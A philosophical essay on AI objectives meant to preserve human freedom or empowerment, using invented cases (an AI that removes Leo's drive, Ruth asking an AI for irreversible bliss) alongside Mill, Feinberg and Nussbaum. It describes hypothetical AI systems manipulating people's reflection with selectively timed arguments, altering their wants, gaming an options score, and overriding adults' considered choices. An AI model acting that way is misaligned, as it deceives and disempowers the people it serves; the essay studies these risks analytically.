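The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the fable to analyse adaptive preferences, which he thought people form through a process they neither control nor notice. He distinguished these from the wants of people who deliberately train themselves to desire less, as the Stoics did.

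Sen's answer was to look at opportunities instead of wants. This works for the fox, because the grapes really are out of reach, but it fails for Leo, who can reach the grapes and no longer wants them. Isaiah Berlin had another good reason for leaving wants out of a definition of freedom. If wants counted, people could become free just by no longer wanting whatever they weren't allowed to do. A target that leaves out wants protects people against this, but it still allows an AI to keep their options and take away their wants.

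Elster suggested that how free you are depends on the number and importance of the things you are free to do and also autonomously want to do. On this view, Leo loses nearly all his freedom, and Vera also gets a low score unless painting counts for a great deal. An AI could also raise people's scores by giving them new desires. The requirement that desires be autonomous is meant to rule this out, but Elster admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of autonomy.

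### Counting the ability to form aims

Nussbaum's list already includes practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life. An AI that had to keep everyone above a threshold for this capability couldn't have done what it did to Leo. Vera would be above the threshold, because she chose her life and could choose another.

It is hard to tell who has the ability to form aims. If a psychologist had asked the professor for a five-year plan, he might have produced a sensible one, since he answered other questions well. He could form aims if someone asked him to, which is the conditional analysis again, applied to planning instead of swimming. If an AI were scored instead on the new aims people form without prompting, it would have a reason to unsettle Vera, who decided on hers years ago.

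A threshold for practical reason also doesn't protect any particular want. Suppose the AI removes only Leo's wish to see his brother. Leo can still reflect on his life and plan the rest of it as well as anyone, so he stays above the threshold. The AI could then remove his interest in the workshop, and perhaps dozens of other wants, before it clearly endangered his ability to plan.

### Letting wants change only through reflection

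A stricter rule would let the AI change what people want only by giving them something to think about and leaving them to reach their own conclusions. This would forbid the intervention on Leo's brain, whether it removed one want or all of them, but would still allow Elster's Stoics to train themselves.

But reflection plays little part in most changes to what people want. People fall in love, lose interest in old hobbies and come to care about a newborn child without first weighing the arguments. If the rule applied to every change in a person's wants, much of ordinary life would count as damage. Even if it applied only to changes that an AI causes, it would forbid an AI to play someone music they might come to love.

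The rule also forbids treatment. A drug that restored LD's drive would have worked directly on his brain, and he could hardly have regained that drive through reflection. Asking for his consent wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who does little except what other people suggest may agree to whatever they suggest.

A capable AI could also manipulate Leo's reflection. It could give him excellent arguments that ambition is pointless, time them for evenings when he was tired, and leave out the best replies. Leo would think hard and reach a sincere conclusion. Even without such a campaign, some of the chatbot users that Sharma and colleagues studied took on value judgements that weren't their own. To tell whether an AI had informed people or steered them, a judge would need to know which arguments it could have offered but didn't. The rule would also permit the change for anyone who thought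 it over and asked for it.

### Keeping the AI away from people's motives

The simplest repair is to forbid the AI to influence motives at all. A designer could put a number on violations by comparing what a person does with what they would have done without the AI:

D = Σ p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each choice with the AI, q is its probability without the AI, and the sum is over all the choices. D is zero if the AI doesn't change the probabilities. It is 1.76 bits if the AI makes Leo stay at home and 2.99 bits if it makes Vera choose at random. An AI that had to keep D small could not pacify Leo or make Vera erratic, so limiting D avoids the conflict between the measures in the table.

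Unfortunately, D is large for many good changes. Opening a library, teaching someone to read, or giving LD a drug that restored his interest in films would all change what people do. D doesn't distinguish between a person who behaves differently because they have a new option and one who does so because the AI has tampered with what they want. It also depends on a forecast of how the person would otherwise have lived, so an AI could excuse itself by predicting that Leo would have lost interest in swimming anyway.

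A narrower rule would forbid the AI from choosing an action only when it does so because of the action's effect on what people want. This would allow libraries and reading lessons but rule out removing Mira's wish to spend in order to protect her savings. It wouldn't cover accidental effects, though. An assistant that arranged everything before Leo had thought of it might leave him wanting less and less, without ever choosing an action for that reason. Nobody has shown that assistants have this effect on healthy people, but if they did, a rule about the AI's reasons would not prevent it. Requiring that any change be reversible wouldn't help much either, because someone who no longer wants anything won't ask for the change to be reversed.

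Each of these rules has gaps, so developers would also need a way to notice when someone has lost their drive. The clinical cases suggest that developers shouldn't rely on the person to report it. The police officer's wife described his sudden apathy to the doctors, and the professor's family and colleagues were far more struck by his transformation than he was. Doctors can measure the loss with a rating scale, as Riveros and colleagues did for LD. People who had known Leo for years could rate him in a similar way, as long as they reported to someone other than the AI and nobody trained the AI to improve the ratings. This check works best when one person changes quickly. If an AI slowly reduced the drive of a whole town, Leo's brother might stop visiting at about the same time as Leo did, and neither would find the other strange.

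## A person who freely chooses permanent bliss

The AI changed Leo without asking him, but Ruth, also an invented example, wants an AI to change her. She is healthy, has friends and enough money, and after years of thought asks the AI to fit an electrode that will keep her in bliss for the rest of her life. She knows that she will lie still while machines look after her, that she will never want to get up, and that nobody can reverse the operation.

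An AI that maximised felt wellbeing would agree to her choice at once. An AI that protected her options would face a conflict, because the chance to enter permanent bliss gives her another option now, but taking it would leave her with none afterwards.

### When the offer raises her score

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Ruth can spend each year in one of four ways, which gives her log₂(4) = 2 bits of choice. If bliss is on offer too, she has five options, or about 2.32 bits. Once she enters, she has 0 bits every year. The AI maximises the sum of these yearly figures, with each year counting 0.95 times as much as the one before. Ignoring old age, the choices she would have in all later years are worth

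0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 2 + 0.95³ × 2 + … = 38 bits

Offering bliss adds 0.32 bits this year and costs 38 bits if she accepts. The offer therefore raises the total only if

chance of acceptance × 38 < 0.32

which means a chance below about 0.85%. The limit is the same if the AI repeats the offer every year and she has the same chance of accepting each time.

| Yearly discount factor | Value of all later choices | Highest chance of acceptance at which the AI makes the offer |
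|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 bits | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 38 bits | 0.85% |
| 0.99 | 198 bits | 0.16% |

So the AI offers bliss only to people who are very unlikely to accept it. It won't offer it to Ruth, who wants it, but will offer it to her neighbour, who finds the idea revolting. The AI also has a reason to discourage people from wanting bliss. If someone has a 10% chance of accepting, and the AI can cut this to 0.5% by persuading them that bliss is dull, then making the offer becomes a net gain by its objective.

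The more elaborate measures are stricter. Heitzig and Potham's objective scores steady power higher. With its parameters for inequality, steadiness and risk all set to 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit on the chance of acceptance falls to about 0.35%. Effective empowerment counts an option only if people sometimes use it, and anyone who chooses permanent bliss loses all their other options. An AI maximising effective empowerment would offer permanent bliss only if the chance of acceptance were below about 1 in 400 billion.

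Heitzig and Potham expect something similar, though they don't analyze it formally. They think an AI that cares about people's later power would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believed they would most probably not do so. Their result that the AI asks for confirmation and then obeys does not help Ruth, because they proved it for an AI that gives no weight to the future.

### Mill on selling yourself into slavery

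In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may not interfere with adults for their own good. Yet he thought that if a man sold himself into slavery, the law should treat the contract as void.

*What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) quotes Mill's argument on the question. Mill argues that we normally leave people's choices alone because we value their liberty, and because choosing something suggests that they find it desirable, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Since he can't leave, his staying doesn't show that slavery suits him. Mill concluded that a principle meant to protect liberty doesn't have to let anyone give it up permanently.

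The philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew from this the principle that we may override people's choices for their own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for them. He thought the principle also justified compulsory seat belts and motorcycle helmets. An AI that refuses Ruth because her later choices are worth 38 bits and the offer only 0.32 applies a numerical version of Dworkin's principle.

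Ten (1980), in *Paternalism*, finds Mill's argument unclear, because Mill lets people give up some freedom for money or comfort and never requires them to end up freer overall. For Ten, the problem arises if someone who agreed to slavery changes his mind. If he comes to detest his life after a few years and stops obeying, and the courts force him back to work, the law is helping one person to harm another who no longer consents. Ten would therefore refuse to enforce a contract for perpetual slavery, but would accept a limited one that came up for frequent renewal. He also wouldn't stop anyone from serving a master for life if they remained willing.

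Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, points out that Mill said the state should not help buyers keep people who sell themselves into slavery, but never said it should forbid the sale.

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty and Privacy*, goes further and holds that an adult's right to run their own life includes the right to give up their freedom. He imagines someone who agrees to become a slave in return for ten million dollars, paid in advance to medical research, and thinks this is no stranger than risking your life to climb mountains. He would still let courts refuse to enforce the contract because of the effects on other people. Enforcement would mean organised manhunts, bringing people back in irons, and prosecuting anyone who sheltered them.

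In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that contains the experience machine, Robert Nozick wrote that a free system would even allow people to sell themselves into slavery. It would also allow them to commit permanently never to do so. Readers still disagree about Mill's short passage on such contracts, which is the subject of Archard's article *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990).

### Bliss without a master

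The loss of future choices counts at least as much against Ruth's plan as against slavery, because a slave can still think, make friends and plan an escape, and Ruth will do none of these.

Mill's point about evidence applies only partly to Ruth. Her contentment won't show that she chose well, since the electrode would make anybody content. But Mill wanted to know whether people found the life they had chosen at least bearable, and Ruth certainly will. In his *Principles of Political Economy*, he also warned that people who bind themselves for life can't judge what they are agreeing to. That warning applies less to Ruth, who has a fairly good idea of how each day will feel, than to a slave, who may turn out to have a cruel master.

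Ten's argument depends on someone wanting to get out, and Ruth never will. He noticed a similar gap in a theory of D. H. Regan's. Regan held that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, crashes and regrets it has in effect harmed another person, his later self. But if the crash kills him, or damages his brain so badly that he can't form new values, there is no later self to have been harmed, so the theory gives grounds to object to the lesser injuries but not to the worst ones. There is good reason to doubt regret as a test for Ruth's case too, since an electrode would be wrong if it left her with occasional regret but fine if it left her with none. Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge such a choice by a person's earlier or later values, but Ruth would approve of hers by either.

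A person in permanent bliss would not try to escape, so nobody would have to hunt them down either. This rules out an easy compromise that is available for slavery, where a state can let someone live as a slave but refuse to help the master if the slave leaves. An electrode works without a court to enforce it, so whoever decides whether to allow Ruth's choice has to do so before the operation.

Sneddon thinks Mill and Dworkin misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. Slaves are as capable of running their own lives as their owners are, so it is unjust to give only the owners the right to do so. A contract can't remove this right, because the right rests on mental capacities that signing a contract doesn't change. This explains why slavery is wrong even when the owner is kind, but it hardly applies to Ruth. If the electrode leaves her capacities intact, other people can still recognise her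 right to run her life, even though she doesn't use it. If it destroys her capacities, she loses the right too, so Sneddon's argument doesn't cover the case where the damage is greatest.

Sneddon also thinks that the ability to direct your own life matters more than any single choice when the two conflict. That counts more directly against Ruth's request. However, Sneddon explains this ability as reflecting on which desires and values are worth having, and Ruth decided on bliss after years of doing that.

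She will still have a master of sorts. Someone has to run the machines that feed her, and they will have more power over her than most slave owners had over their slaves. She won't complain if they neglect her. If the AI runs the machines, it will be judging a request to put someone entirely under its own control.

### Nussbaum's thresholds and a person who declines them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum targets capabilities rather than functionings to leave many ways of life open without favouring one account of the good life. Ruth could therefore lie in bliss all day, just as a monk may fast, as long as she could still get up. But she is asking to lose that ability, along with nearly every other capability on Nussbaum's list.

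Nussbaum's examples don't settle whether she would let Ruth choose permanent bliss. Her ban on selling yourself into slavery suggests that she would refuse. But she mostly leaves hard drugs and dangerous sports to politics, and these can also destroy every capability a person has. The difference may be that a mountaineer accepts a small chance of losing everything, while Ruth accepts a certainty. In that case, someone has to decide how large a chance to allow.

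It also matters whether the thresholds are claims people hold or targets to be met. People can usually decline to press a claim, so a government that offered Ruth all ten capabilities would have done its duty to her even if she gave them up. But if an AI were scored on the share of people above the thresholds, her choice would lower its score, and it would have a reason to stop her whatever she said.

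### People who want to die

Stephen Zhao raised suicide, a more familiar final choice, in the discussion of Cannell's proposal. An AI that maximised people's empowerment would prevent suicide, because the dead have no options. Zhao called it a nightmare scenario for someone to want to die, be unable to, and feel worse and worse.

Cannell replied with the case of Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Bob would earlier have wanted the AI to prevent this, and even now he would probably accept a cure if he believed it would work. Cannell inferred that a perfectly aligned AI would prevent suicide, argued that an AI aiming to empower people would too, and counted this in favour of empowerment.

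This is convincing about Bob, whose wish to die has a cause that the AI can treat. It doesn't help someone whose suffering nobody can relieve, unless the AI is powerful enough to ensure there are no such people. It also gives some support to Ruth's electrode. Cannell assumes that people who want to die would prefer to stop suffering without dying, and permanent bliss would let them do that. But bliss and death both score 0 bits, so an AI that counted only options would have no reason to offer a patient in agony one rather than the other.

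The ethicist Richard Doerflinger, an opponent of assisted suicide, compared it to slavery. He argued that anyone who values freedom must restrict choices that destroy it, and that a corpse has even less freedom than a slave. Sneddon rejects the argument because it treats freedom as what ultimately matters. Sneddon thinks freedom matters because it lets people direct their lives, and deciding how one's life ends can be part of directing it.

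Several countries allow assisted dying, and their laws don't depend on how many options a patient would lose. In Oregon, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live and is able to make the decision. The patient must normally ask more than once and wait between requests. Canada allows assisted dying even for some people who are not close to death but have a serious and incurable condition. Their assessment must take at least 90 days, and they must have a chance to change their minds immediately before the procedure.

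Roughly two-thirds of the people who have received a prescription under Oregon's law have died by taking the drugs. Doctors have to check whether a patient qualifies, but they don't have to turn away patients who seem likely to take the drugs. An AI that maximised options would turn them away, though it would be more lenient with people near death, who have fewer choices to lose. If Ruth had only one later year of choices, those choices would be worth 1.9 bits, and the limit would rise from 0.85% to about 17%.

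None of these laws would help Ruth, who is neither ill nor suffering. But they show that a society can treat a final choice as a question of who is entitled to make it and how to catch mistakes.

### Options as a quantity and as a right

Feinberg's view of slavery rests on a distinction between how many options someone has and who has the right to decide about them. He applies it to treatments that change what a person is able to choose. These can open or close options, with or without consent. One example in this table, about a person dragged out of a police state, is Feinberg's own.

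| Effect on options | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Opens them | A drug that restores a patient's drive | Dragging someone over the border from a police state into a democracy |
| Closes them | Ruth's electrode | What the AI did to Leo |

An AI that maximises options judges by the rows, so it would approve of dragging people over the border and would refuse Ruth. Feinberg, who judges by the columns, thinks that freedom is one good among many, that people can reasonably exchange a lot of it for contentment, and that others must not interfere with a voluntary, fully informed choice.

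He makes an exception for children. Parents should keep as many of a child's most important options open as they can until the child is old enough to choose among them. An AI could likewise preserve a ten-year-old's options but let Ruth give hers up. This would also explain why maximising people's options seems sensible when we don't know what they want, but overbearing once they have told us.

### What the AI could tell Ruth

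The AI could forbid permanent bliss to everyone. This is the safest answer if people might be confused or manipulated, and it means nobody could talk the AI into an exception. The main objection is that a ban takes an important decision about Ruth's life away from her to protect options she doesn't want. Ten points out that people can break away from friends and relatives who interfere with them, but can't escape the state. An AI that could stop Ruth wherever she went would be even harder to escape.

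It could instead permit bliss after a delay and some checks. If the law allowed lifelong contracts at all, Mill wanted every possible safeguard to ensure that people had thought carefully before making them, and an impartial authority that could release people later. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg also allows interference when a self-harming choice is not substantially voluntary. According to Pérez Salazar, a choice is voluntary on this view only if the person is competent and is not under duress, manipulated, mistaken about the consequences, or in circumstances that temporarily distort their judgement.

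Checks like these would catch someone who asked for bliss the week after a divorce. But Ruth can't fully understand what she is choosing until she has tried it, and trying it may make her unable to refuse. A rat that has felt the current goes back to the lever, but we don't call that an informed choice. And no authority could release Ruth later, because the operation is irreversible.

A reversible version would be better. Suppose the machine switched off for one day a year, and Ruth then decided with a clear head whether to go back. Even an AI that maximised options would agree to this, because she would have five options (2.32 bits) every year, whether or not she chose bliss each time. The arrangement is like Ten's renewable contract and Nozick's experience machine, which people leave every two years to choose what to experience next. Ruth would lose one day of bliss a year if she is right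 about what she wants, and she could leave if she is wrong.

After ten years, however, her friends would have moved on and her skills would have faded, so the five options might no longer be open to her in practice. The day out would also be a poor safeguard if she spent it craving the machine. A machine with a day out still seems better than an irreversible operation, and a designer who could build such a machine would have little reason to offer permanent bliss instead.

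The AI could also permit permanent bliss, as Nozick's view of slavery suggests. One objection, which Arneson raised against Mill and Pérez Salazar summarises, is that the freedom to make dangerous choices mostly benefits people who choose well and may leave those who choose badly even worse off. Bliss would probably appeal most to people who were poor, ill or lonely. Mill saw something similar in the marriages of his time, which women entered willingly because they had few other ways to live. If bliss were freely available, other people might also feel less need to improve the conditions that made it attractive. If Ruth had young children, their claims on her would give the AI a reason to refuse that didn't depend on her own good.

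Finally, the AI could treat Ruth's options as a right that she may waive. It would need her consent to take them away, but it would not have to stop her from giving them up. We treat most rights this way. For example, someone with a right to medical care may refuse it, and we don't count that as a failure of the right.

This right would have to limit what the AI may do, whatever the effect on its score. Telling a maximising AI to ignore options that people waive would not be enough. If Ruth's lost options no longer counted against the score, the offer would add 0.32 bits however likely she was to accept, and the AI would offer bliss to everyone. If the score also counted how people felt, the AI would urge them to accept. The AI also should not suggest bliss or judge whether a person's consent is valid.

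The best objection to a waivable right is that its protection depends entirely on consent, which a capable AI could manipulate people into giving. The victims of most mistakes about consent eventually complain, but people whom an AI had talked into permanent bliss would never object, and they would look just like people who had chosen it freely.
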